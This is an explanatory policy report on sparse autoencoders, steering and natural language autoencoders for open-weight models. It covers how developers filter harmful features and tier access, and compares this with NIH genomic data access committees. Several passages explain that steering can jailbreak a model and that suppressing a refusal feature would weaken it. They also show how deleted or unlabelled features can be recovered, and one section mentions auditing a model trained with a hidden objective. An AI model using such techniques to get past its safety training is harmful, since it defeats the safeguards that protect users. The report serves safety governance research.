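# Tiered access to interpretability tools for openly released AI models

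## What are interpretability tools, and what does it mean to filter them?

Interpretability tools are programs and datasets that show what a neural network represents internally while it runs. Some also let users change what the network does. Researchers build many of these tools for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and often publish them for anyone to download. At least one developer removed the parts it judged harmful from its public release and has offered them only to safety researchers who ask. This is a simple case of tiered access, in which rules give different users different parts or uses of a resource according to risk and approval.

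### Weights, activations and open models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The program splits incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The newsletter Understanding AI compares word vectors to latitude and longitude, since each gives a position, but in a space with thousands of dimensions where related words lie close together. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it, and the program uses the final total to predict the next token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it at any point are the model's activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every token.

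An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Anyone with the weights can pause the computation at any layer, copy or overwrite the activations, and then resume. They can also retrain the model. A customer of a closed model normally sees only its input and output text.

Activations are hard to interpret even for someone who has access to them. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 4,096 activations for every token at each of its 36 layers, and a single one rarely means anything obvious. Interpretability tools are meant to translate these numbers into something people can understand.

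### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common published tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as a detector for one concept. In its example, the phrase "I like cats" activates a feature for words related to cats.

The encoder multiplies the activation, h, by a matrix and adds an offset, which produces one score for every feature in the dictionary. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero, giving z. The decoder holds a direction d for each feature, which is a vector with as many entries as h. It multiplies each nonzero score by its feature's direction, then adds up the results and a constant offset to give a reconstruction, ĥ. The error, ε = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the reconstruction misses.

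Developers enforce sparsity in different ways. The SAE in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 release from a company that specialises in interpretability, turns negative scores into zeros and trains the network to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the scores, so that every active feature costs something. A larger β gives fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a blunter rule called Top-k, which keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest, with k at 50 or 100. Its dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features, sixteen times the length of the activation, so fewer than 0.2% of them are active on any one token.

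An SAE learns its features during training, without a predefined list of concepts. The features are numbered but not named, and some, known as dead features, never become active.

For example, suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, the dictionary had four features, and the current activation were h = (2, 1.96, 2.28). Suppose also that the encoder scores each feature by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products, and that the sparsity rule keeps the two features with the highest scores.

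| Feature | Direction d | Score | After Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cooking | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pirate speech | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Legal language | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.37 | 0 |

The decoder computes 3.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) = (2, 1.8, 2.4). The error is (0, 0.16, −0.12), and its squared length is only 0.04. Three numbers that were hard to interpret can now be read, to a close approximation, as a strong "Chinese text" feature plus a weaker "cooking" feature.

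### Steering

The same directions work in reverse. To steer a model, a user adds a feature's direction to the activation, or subtracts it, while the model is running:

h' = h + αd

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it, without changing the model's weights. In the toy case, suppressing the Chinese-text feature with α = −3 gives h' = (2, 1.96, 2.28) − (0, 1.8, 2.4) = (2, 0.16, −0.12). The cooking component and the small error are unchanged. Goodfire designs its interventions so that changing one feature leaves the error term as it was, and everything the SAE failed to capture still reaches the later layers.

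*Qwen-Scope* includes a real version of this example. A Qwen3 model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the features by how strongly they activated on the bad response and found one for Chinese text (feature 6159) near the top. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered in English.

The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a pirate-speech feature. At a strength of 0.4, a few traces of pirate speech appeared, and at around 0.5 the style shifted completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many were wrong, with distances rescaled to nautical units. By 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the language model grading the answers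 still gave them high marks, so steering can look more successful than it is.

Suppression is also less reliable than amplification. Goodfire often found "echo" features, near-duplicates that are active on similar inputs. One of them was normally enough to turn a behaviour on, but preventing the behaviour frequently required setting several to negative values.

An SAE is only one source of steering directions. Researchers can also run a model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. The model's own neurons, which are single units inside its layers, are a third source. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active. That vector is a column of the model's weights, so it comes with the download. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that these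 vectors steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do.

### The parts of a release

In practice, "releasing an SAE" means releasing a bundle of interpretability artefacts, each of which the developer can publish or withhold separately.

| Part | What it is | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| SAE weights | The encoder and decoder matrices | Compute which features are active on any text; extract any direction |
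| Feature labels | A short description of each feature | Find a feature by its meaning |
| Example texts | Passages on which a feature is active | Check a label, or write a new one |
| Steering vectors | Single directions, ready to add | Change one behaviour without the rest of the SAE |
| Hosted steering | A website or programming interface that runs the model | Steer without owning hardware or holding any file |

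Goodfire released the parts of its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, separately. According to the model card, anyone could download the SAE's weights, but the feature labels were available through the company's hosted service.

Withholding labels is a substantial restriction, because without them a dictionary of 65,000 numbered directions is close to useless to someone looking for a particular concept. Developers produce the labels automatically. For each feature, Goodfire collected passages that activated it, both weakly and strongly, and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they had in common. To score the label, Goodfire then gave a model the label and two passages and asked which one activated the feature. In a harder version, the wrong passages came from the ten features with the most similar labels. The method works poorly for some of the most influential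 features, which tend to be active on punctuation or formatting tokens. For those, Claude described the token but missed the information about context that the feature carried.

Labels make features easy to search. The public platform Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors by comparing a typed phrase with the labels. Users can also search without labels by submitting a text, which the platform runs through a model to find the features that respond most strongly. *Qwen-Scope* describes a more careful version of this method, in which a researcher collects examples with and without a property and looks for the features whose average activity differs most between the two sets. Anyone with the model and the SAE weights can run these label-free searches themselves.

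They can also make new labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. Neuronpedia has put its own automatic labels on Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. So if the SAE's weights and the model are public, hiding the labels causes only a short delay for anyone with a modest budget.

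### What filtering does

An unfiltered release contains every feature the tool found, while a filtered release omits those the developer judges harmful. To filter, the developer first needs a list of forbidden categories. McGrath, in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, names harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. A person or a language model then sorts the features into acceptable and unacceptable, based on their labels and example texts. The developer either deletes each unacceptable feature, by removing its row from the encoder and its direction from the decoder, or hides its label but leaves the numbers in the file. Example texts need a separate filter, since a harmless feature can have an objectionable passage among its examples. A hosted service also needs to filter users' prompts and the answers they receive, and Goodfire moderated all of these.

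Suppose we delete the entry for Chinese text from the toy dictionary and run the same prompt. The model's activation is still (2, 1.96, 2.28), because deleting the entry doesn't change the model. The two highest scores are now cooking at 2.0 and pirate speech at 0.2, so the reconstruction is (2, 0.16, −0.12) and the error grows to (0, 1.8, 2.4). Its squared length rises from 0.04 to 9. The concept is now in the error, which in this simple example points exactly along the deleted direction. A real SAE's error also contains everything else the SAE missed, which would make the deleted direction much harder to pick out. But filtering a real SAE also changes only a description of the model, so the model keeps the deleted concept.

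Outsiders can't easily judge how much a filter removes. McGrath and colleagues reported removing about 30% of the features in their SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% in their SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, so neither measures how much harmful material there was. The researchers were mostly concerned about graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAEs had picked up from the chat logs used to train them.

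A filter that relies on labels can also make mistakes when the labels are wrong. One feature left in Goodfire's filtered SAE for Llama 3.3 70B is now labeled "provide harmful output" on Neuronpedia, in a label written by a small Google model. This doesn't prove that the filter failed, because the label may be wrong, or the feature may respond to harmful requests and help the model refuse them. Echo features are a more worrying source of error. Amplification usually needs only one copy, so a filter that deletes three near-duplicates and misses a fourth has probably achieved little.

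A feature in the dictionary can be used to detect a concept in text as well as to steer the model. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, builds a toxicity classifier from features that respond to toxic text. Deleting those features to stop people from amplifying them also takes them away from people who want to detect toxic text. This is the main reason to keep the removed features and offer them to researchers.

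### Tools with no list to delete from

Unlike the methods above, a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), does not need a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an NLA that starts as two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes in an activation and writes a few short passages of text about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor reproduce the activation accurately. After training, the pair recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

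The verbalizer's text is often wrong in its details. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that did not appear in the passage. The themes are more reliable than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

An NLA can also steer a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. Adding the difference to the activation made the model end the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

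An NLA has no entry for rabbits that a developer could delete. Its verbalizer can write about anything the model has words for, and its reconstructor will turn any description into a direction. To filter an NLA, a developer would have to retrain it, or run it as a hosted service and screen the text going in and out. The developer could also publish the verbalizer but withhold the reconstructor, which would let people read activations without an easy way to edit them. The problem matters for safety work because NLAs can find things that SAEs miss. In one test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Auditors with an NLA could identify the root cause even without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

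### Four levels of access

A developer can make any of these artefacts available at one of four levels.

Open access means that anyone can download the file, anonymously and for any purpose the licence allows. With registered access, the user must first give a name and accept terms, but nobody assesses the request. With approved access, a reviewer considers who is asking and what they want to do, and may refuse. Goodfire offers this type of access to safety researchers, who apply by email, and the company evaluates each request. At all three levels the user gets a copy, and from then on the developer depends on the user's good faith or on the law.

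Under hosted-only access, the artefact stays on the provider's computers, and users send requests that the provider can log, limit or reject. Such a service can still be open to anyone. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* advertises free tools, including steering and NLAs, that need "no setup and no GPU". When someone steers a model there, Neuronpedia saves the resulting activations to make pages load faster, not to police users. A provider can also combine access levels, for instance by reserving a hosted tool for approved users. Researchers lose a hosted tool if its host stops running it. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface, but copies of the SAE weights that people had already downloaded still worked.

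## How have developers released or restricted these tools so far?

Goodfire, Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team and Anthropic have all published interpretability artefacts for open-weight models. Only Goodfire reports removing features for being harmful. The other three describe no filter and rely on licences or, in Qwen's case, a written ban to discourage misuse. Artefacts from all four are also on Neuronpedia, which has its own rules.

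### Goodfire's filter

Goodfire has filtered its SAEs since its first public product, a chat interface from September 2024 that let visitors steer Llama 3 8B. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) reported that the company had filtered out "a significant portion" of the harmful features, which implies that some remained. McGrath also wanted to use steering for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Steering can jailbreak a model, making it do something its safety training taught it to refuse, and Goodfire had already worked on this with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Filtered SAEs are poorly suited to such work, so McGrath invited safety researchers to email the company for the missing features.

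Goodfire's next product, a hosted service called Ember, covered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users. In Ember's Auto Steer mode, a user typed a short prompt and the software chose which features to adjust and how strongly. In one demonstration, the software turned up the model's refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak attempt, which made the model much harder to jailbreak. Turning that feature down would presumably make the model easier to jailbreak, and there is no obvious reason why a filter that sorts features by topic would remove it.

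On 10 January 2025, Goodfire put the SAEs themselves online, one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. According to their model cards (description pages) on Hugging Face, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* and *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the company removed "toxic features" before release. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* doesn't mention the removal. A researcher who doesn't read the cards could mistake a gap in the SAE for a fact about Llama, for instance by concluding that the model has few features for violence.

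The chat logs that McGrath and colleagues blamed for the graphic criminal content came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Goodfire had picked this dataset because it gave the best results. In McGrath's earlier experiments, SAEs trained on web text transferred less well to chat, and more varied mixtures of data produced more dead features and fewer features useful for steering. Goodfire might have avoided some of the graphic features by choosing different data, but that would have made the tool worse.

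This filter was closer to content moderation than to a defence against catastrophic misuse. McGrath and colleagues did not believe that open SAEs for the leading open models of late 2024 meaningfully affected biological risks or persuasion, because the models themselves did not seem capable enough. That argument depends on the limits of those models, so it needs to be reassessed for each stronger one. Goodfire promised to track these risks and to develop safety evaluations as the basis for a "Responsible Scaling Plan". The January 2025 announcement and the two model cards include no results from such evaluations.

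### How researchers could ask for the rest

Applicants request access from Goodfire by email. McGrath wrote that the company evaluates requests "carefully to ensure responsible usage". In its posts and model cards, Goodfire does not define a safety researcher, explain what evidence applicants should send, give criteria for approval, report how many people have applied or succeeded, or offer a route of appeal. It is also unclear what successful applicants receive. McGrath and colleagues refer to "unmoderated SAEs", which suggests the complete file, while the model cards offer access to "the features we've removed".

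Goodfire may well have applied sensible rules in private. But a doctoral student with no contacts at the company can't tell whether applying is worth the trouble, and a refused applicant can't tell whether the problem was the project, their credentials or something else. Without figures on requests and approvals, it's also impossible to learn from the case, because Goodfire might have approved every request or none, or received hardly any.

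In February 2026, Goodfire announced the end of the demo and the programming interface. With Ember gone, the company lost its only means of monitoring and screening what people typed and what the model answered. People also lost the place where the model cards had sent them for feature labels. Two filtered files remained on Hugging Face, and the cards still offered the rest by email.

### Three releases with no reported filter

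Google DeepMind faced a similar choice with some of the same data. In December 2025 it released SAEs and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) calls this the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, with more than a trillion trained parameters. For the chat versions, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) took user prompts from two public datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M. Gemma wrote new replies to those prompts and may have refused some, so its SAEs may not contain the same graphic features that Goodfire found. Still, McDougall and colleagues describe the training in detail without mentioning any step to remove harmful features. Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* doesn't mention one either.

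Google DeepMind illustrated its announcement with a feature that another developer might have deleted. The feature relates to online scams and fraudulent emails. Phrases that activate it include "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam", so it seems to respond to warnings about fraud as well as to fraud itself. A reviewer using Goodfire's list of categories could reasonably classify it as a malicious behaviour, but Google DeepMind used it to show how a model recognises a suspicious email.

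The Qwen team identified features that make a model repeat itself endlessly, then found that they are also active when a user asks the model to repeat a question. The team decided not to suppress these features during training because that might have damaged ordinary repetition. A developer who wants to filter harmful features faces a similar problem whenever a feature has both good and bad uses.

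McDougall and colleagues were open about the offensive uses of their tools. Their suggested projects include finding new jailbreaks as well as detecting and fixing them. They also gave advice on steering in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommending particular dictionary sizes and sparsity levels for finding features connected to a behaviour.

*Qwen-Scope* describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models, covering every layer of each. The developers probably did not remove the toxic features, because the paper's toxicity classifier depends on them. The only filtering the paper mentions is that the developers discarded extremely large activations during training, which they did to keep training stable rather than to reduce harm.

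In May 2026, Anthropic published verbalizers for four open models, along with the reconstructors that make steering possible. It could have published the verbalizers alone. The collection *NLA Models* (kitft) lists eight files, a verbalizer and a reconstructor each for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic also published the training code, so people can make NLAs for other open models. It did not release the NLAs it had trained for Claude, whose weights are closed.

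Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the release is meant to support further research. The benefit to safety work is real but still modest. In the auditing test described earlier, auditors with an NLA but no training data succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, versus less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. Anthropic lists false explanations and high running costs as limitations, but the announcement doesn't discuss misuse.

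These tools have few users so far. Hugging Face has counted roughly 2,000 downloads in a month for the most popular NLA file and 58 in a month for Goodfire's 8B SAE. Downloads only roughly indicate the number of users, since one person can download a file many times and others may get it elsewhere. But if the figures are roughly right, a developer could probably review requests for a file like Goodfire's by hand.

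### What the licences and the Qwen ban cover

Google released Gemma Scope 2 under CC BY 4.0, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they give credit, and lists no forbidden uses. Gemma 3 itself is covered by Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which incorporate a separate policy on prohibited uses. These terms still bind anyone who steers the model with an unrestricted SAE. Goodfire's cards likewise require users to accept Meta's licence for the relevant Llama model.

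The NLAs have different licences, even though one team made them all. The Qwen version is listed under Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict the purposes of use (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*). The Gemma version is listed under Gemma's licence (Featherless AI, *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, 2026) and the Llama version under Meta's (Featherless AI, *Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av*, 2026). The rules therefore depend on which company trained the base model, although the tool works in the same way on all of them. Anthropic could have been more restrictive. Google's terms, for example, let developers add their own conditions to modified versions of Gemma as long as these don't conflict with Google's.

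The Qwen team wrote usage restrictions specifically for its interpretability tools, and began them by admitting that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". The restrictions forbid people to use the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research. They also forbid people to create or spread harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation and bear all legal liability. Qwen repeats the restrictions as a caution in the documentation for one of the larger SAEs.

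Taken literally, the first part is so broad that it covers a company that suppresses the Chinese-text feature to stop its customer-service chatbot from switching languages, because the company is interfering with the model for a commercial purpose. Yet the paper presents the SAEs as practical tools for developers, and its steering example fixes this same fault. The second part could also cover a safety team that generates violent text to train a classifier, since the exception for scientific research appears only in the first part. The project owner reserves the right of final interpretation, so a user in doubt has no independent body to ask.

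Enforcement would be difficult because violators keep their working copies of the SAE files. The team would also have to learn about the violation, and the release includes no way to detect one. The ban may still deter large companies that care about their legal position.

### Neuronpedia as the shared host

People can try many of these artefacts without downloading them, because Neuronpedia runs them on its own computers. Decode Research operates the site, which hosts releases from Goodfire, Alibaba and OpenAI, as well as many from independent researchers. Its rules are short and informal. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids anything illegal, although the operators say they are "not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". They also threaten to ban people who are abusive or harmful to other users. The terms do not mention steering a model towards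 dangerous or graphic output.

Neuronpedia stores the results of steering and of some searches, which other people can browse only if the user shares a link. Registered users supply an email address through a service such as GitHub, and Neuronpedia's policy suggests that anyone uneasy about this create a throwaway account. The site therefore has some record of what people did but only weak evidence of who they were, and the policy doesn't describe any review of either.

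Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B shows how much a second host can change the effect of a developer's restrictions. In autumn 2025, Neuronpedia added its own labels and example texts for the SAE, along with a way to find the features most active on any prompt. It enabled steering on 22 November. By February 2026, Goodfire was phasing out its own service, but the features remained available on Neuronpedia, whose *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page still listed the SAE after the site added NLAs in May. Goodfire had screened prompts and answers for harmful content, but Neuronpedia's terms mention no such screening.

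Inexpensive models write the new labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, labeled one feature ["following steps or solutions"]. Where a feature has no label, Neuronpedia displays a button that generates one with Claude Haiku 4.5. The example texts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same set of conversations that Goodfire's graphic features came from. Goodfire had filtered the examples in its first interface as well as the features, and Neuronpedia has now produced a new set of examples. The deleted features are still missing because Neuronpedia uses the filtered file.

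NLAs may further reduce the work of labelling features. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave SAE directions from Gemma 3 27B to an NLA's verbalizer, which wrote passable descriptions of some features. They had no explanation for this and called their test "super unscientific". If the method holds up, though, a user could label a feature without collecting examples of the text that activates it.

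Neuronpedia also hosts features that many developers would consider harmful. Arditi and Chen published SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to study misaligned personas, in which a model takes on a badly behaved character. The site provides steering examples for the Llama version. These SAEs cover seven layers, including layer 19, from which Goodfire had removed toxic features. Goodfire's decision applied only to its own file, so other researchers could still analyse the same activations and publish what they found.

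The one firm limit that Lin and Chanin describe is on volume, and it is meant to share scarce computing power fairly. Each user of the NLA programming interface can make 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or up to 1,920 tokens an hour. Researchers can email the site to ask for more capacity, much as they would email Goodfire to ask for deleted features.

Neuronpedia lets people download its feature data in bulk, including labels and example texts, so they can use it off the site. It also accepts new SAEs and NLAs from outside contributors, so its catalogue isn't limited to what the large developers publish. Not every listed release can be run on the site, however. The *Qwen3.5-27B* page, for instance, let visitors browse the features from Qwen-Scope when the site had not enabled live use of the model.

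The table compares the releases with Neuronpedia's hosted service. "None reported" means that the developer's documentation doesn't mention removing harmful features, though the developer may still have removed some.

| Release or service | Opened | Removed | Prohibited | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's Ember | Labels and steering, until Goodfire deprecated the service | Harmful features | Prompts and outputs that failed its filters | Goodfire monitored prompts and outputs |
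| Goodfire's SAE files | SAEs for one layer of each of two Llama models | About 30% of features (8B) and 3.5% (70B), including dead ones | Uses barred by Meta's licence | No use after download |
| Gemma Scope 2 | SAEs and related tools for every layer of Gemma 3 | None reported | Nothing in the tools' licence; Gemma has its own terms | No use after download |
| Qwen-Scope | SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models | None reported | Non-scientific interference with models; harmful content | No use after download |
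| Anthropic's NLAs | Verbalizers and reconstructors for four open models; training code | None reported | Depends on the base model's licence | No use after download |
| Neuronpedia | Labels, searches, steering, NLAs and bulk data | None reported; Goodfire's deletions remain | Illegal use; abuse of other users | Steering results and some searches; email address at login |

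## How do genomic data access committees control sensitive data?

Goodfire decides privately who may see the features it removed, but similar decisions in genomics are much better documented. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds genetic data from study participants, often on condition that scientists use it only for certain purposes. Researchers who want the data apply to a data access committee (DAC), which decides whether to allow the use they describe. NIH publishes its rules, the projects it approves and a count of the violations it finds.

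This section's main example is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which links people's genetic data to their traits and illnesses. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 28 repositories of individual genomic data that NIH runs or supports, including dbGaP, and found that 21 of them restrict access.

### One request from start to finish

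Suppose a cardiology professor wants to search dbGaP for genetic variants linked to heart failure. Under the rules in NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, she can apply because she is a permanent employee of her university, supervises staff and can take responsibility for how they use the data. Her doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers can't apply, but they may work on the data under her supervision.

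A researcher starts by choosing datasets. dbGaP sorts the participants in each study into consent groups, whose members all agreed to the same uses of their data. One group may have agreed to research of any kind, and another only to research on heart disease. The groups don't overlap, so she needs permission for each one if she wants to study all the participants in a study.

Her main document is a research use statement, which dbGaP limits to 2,000 characters. She describes her aims, study design and planned analysis, names any collaborators at other institutions, and explains why the project fits the limits on the data. She also writes a shorter summary for non-specialists. If the committee approves the request, NIH will post both texts online with her name and university, so anyone can compare her later papers with what she promised.

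The form then goes to a signing official, an administrator who can legally bind the university. By signing, the university certifies that the statement is truthful, that the professor is in good standing with no known sanctions, and that the project complies with the law and local ethics rules. The professor must also name a senior IT official who can vouch for the university's computer security. NIH (2026) estimates that an application takes the researcher 45 minutes and the signing official 30.

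The request then goes to a committee, which compares her statement with the limits on each consent group. Her project fits the group that agreed to heart research, but a project on alcohol addiction would not. The committee may ask for more detail if the purpose is unclear or if the research might stigmatise a group of people. Its review takes two weeks on average, not counting the time the university takes to sign. If the committee rejects the request, it gives a reason, and she can revise and resubmit the application.

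Once the professor has approval, she can download the data. Her obligations are set out in the Data Use Certification, an agreement between her, her university and NIH. She may use the data only for the project she described, and a new research question needs a new request. She may not try to identify participants, sell the data or pass it to anyone outside the approved group. If she or the university discovers a security breach or any other violation, they have 24 hours to tell NIH. They then have three business days to send a written report on what happened and how they will prevent a repeat.

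Permission lasts for one year. Before it runs out, the professor reports her progress, publications and any violations, and either renews the project or closes it. If she does neither within 42 days of the deadline, dbGaP suspends her account. When she closes the project, she and the university must destroy every copy of the data and any derived data. They may keep the minimum data needed to support published results, in encrypted form, but they can't use it to investigate anything new. If she moves to another university, she has to close the project and apply again from there, because officials at her old university were responsible for enforcing the terms.

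### A check on purpose more than on character

The committee mainly checks whether a project fits what the participants agreed to, and gives much less weight to the applicant's character. NIH's list of common reasons for rejection starts with ethics approval letters that don't meet the requirements and research statements that conflict with the limits on the data. The other reasons are clerical, such as applicants naming themselves as their own signing official or giving the official's personal Gmail address instead of a university one.

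NIH leaves most of the judgement about an applicant's trustworthiness to her university, which hired her and must certify her good standing. Other schemes focus on the individual researcher, through registered access or reusable "passports".

This division of labour works because the committee doesn't have to invent its own standard. Participants signed consent forms, and the institution that submitted the data turned those forms into a list of permitted uses. Goodfire's removed features have no such list. A committee controlling access to them would need to write one, perhaps allowing tests of a model's refusals or the training of a filter for violent text, and justify each choice itself.

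Checking the purpose also offers little protection against applicants who lie about it. Someone who wants to jailbreak a model to cause harm could submit a plausible red-teaming proposal that fits the permitted uses, since much of the technical work is the same. NIH has some indirect protection because its applicants are senior people with careers to lose, and their universities also sign the agreement. A developer could require the same, but that would exclude independent researchers, who have made many of the SAEs on Neuronpedia.

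### Speed and consistency

In the 2023 fiscal year, researchers made about 47,200 requests for data in NIH's restricted repositories, and committees approved around 78% of them. Applicants who aren't approved can correct their mistakes and apply again.

It is harder to establish whether two committees would give the same answer to the same request. *Controlled Access under Review*, a study of genomic data governance, found that committees differ greatly in design and working methods. Some serve a whole institution or research consortium and meet regularly, while others are small groups that meet as needed. The two main central databases, dbGaP and the European Genome-phenome Archive, also organise their committees differently.

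*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 11% of committees let a single member process a request, 52% assign it to a few members, and 37% require the full committee. For the final decision, 41% of committees require unanimity, 41% use a majority vote, and 15% leave it to the chair. A borderline request probably has a better chance with a single reviewer than with a committee in which every member has a veto. To measure the effect, researchers would need to send identical applications to several committees and compare the decisions.

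NIH found similar problems in its own system. According to *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026), an internal working group reported in 2021 that NIH had no common framework for sharing data or standard way to manage risk across repositories. The committees and other oversight bodies also had little contact with one another. By then, dbGaP had been running for more than a decade, and NIH had written rules and full-time staff. AI developers who each set up their own review would probably diverge at least as much.

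Workloads vary too. In the global survey, 57% of committees received fewer than 10 requests a month and 17% received more than 100. 71% of members said their job descriptions didn't explicitly include committee work. A developer controlling access to an unfiltered SAE would probably receive few requests, like the quieter committees, but someone would still need paid time to review them.

### Violations that someone noticed

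By 1 July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. That is about one violation for every 1,100 approvals.

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes all 38 cases. About half began with a mistake by NIH, one of its committees or the scientists who submitted the data. One scientist submitted data from 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing. Committees twice approved requests by accident. Once, a software bug recorded a rejection as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data.

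In seven cases, researchers used data for work they had not described in their request, or expanded a project before the committee had agreed. Others broke the rules on sharing. One researcher put restricted data on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it, and another gave data to a journal whose editors had asked for it during peer review. None of the listed cases involved selling data or trying to identify a participant. NIH's suspensions lasted one to six months, after which the researcher could apply again.

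These figures cover only the violations NIH learned about, and detection depended heavily on researchers' honesty. In one case, a trainee asked NIH how to acknowledge a dataset in a conference talk, and NIH learned that the trainee had submitted an abstract before the rules allowed. In another, a researcher noticed that a project had gone beyond the approved request and reported it. A scientist who quietly used data for a second project and never published the results would probably not be counted.

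The percentage is also low partly because NIH counts requests, not laboratories. One application can contain many requests, since each consent group needs its own approval. NIH's 2026 estimate assumes that about 1,100 researchers will submit roughly 4,500 initial applications a year, about a tenth of the number of requests in 2023. A single laboratory can therefore hold many approvals, so the share of laboratories that have broken a rule is probably well above 0.1%.

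Newer figures have the same weakness. GAO obtained information on 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024. In ten, researchers didn't cite an NIH database in a publication, which GAO didn't consider a security or data management problem. Seven involved research outside the approved request, and another seven were security breaches such as compromised servers.

At the violation rate implied by the earlier figures, the roughly 37,000 approvals in fiscal 2023 alone would have led to about 33 violations. NIH confirmed only 40 in almost six years. The comparison is rough, partly because GAO's figures cover other repositories as well as dbGaP. Researchers may have become more careful, or the number of requests may have grown much faster than NIH's ability to check on them.

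GAO warned that NIH might be missing violations that researchers didn't report. NIH learned of violations from annual reports, confessions and whistleblowers, and it did not proactively check whether universities encrypted the data or locked up their servers. Officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be difficult with so much research to oversee. GAO replied that NIH could make better use of the reports it already collected.

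Despite these gaps, NIH could recall data because it knew who had received each dataset. After it learned about the 77 people who hadn't agreed to broad sharing, it contacted all 64 approved users who had downloaded the file and confirmed that they had destroyed their copies and analyses. NIH presumably had to rely on their word. A developer who lets people download an SAE anonymously wouldn't know whom to contact.

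NIH has also become more lenient with researchers who report their own violations. Before 2018, the researcher who reported going beyond the approved request received a three-month suspension. In the later period, NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who found their own violation and corrected it quickly. This leniency is probably sensible, because NIH depends so much on researchers reporting themselves.

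### Tighter rules since 2024

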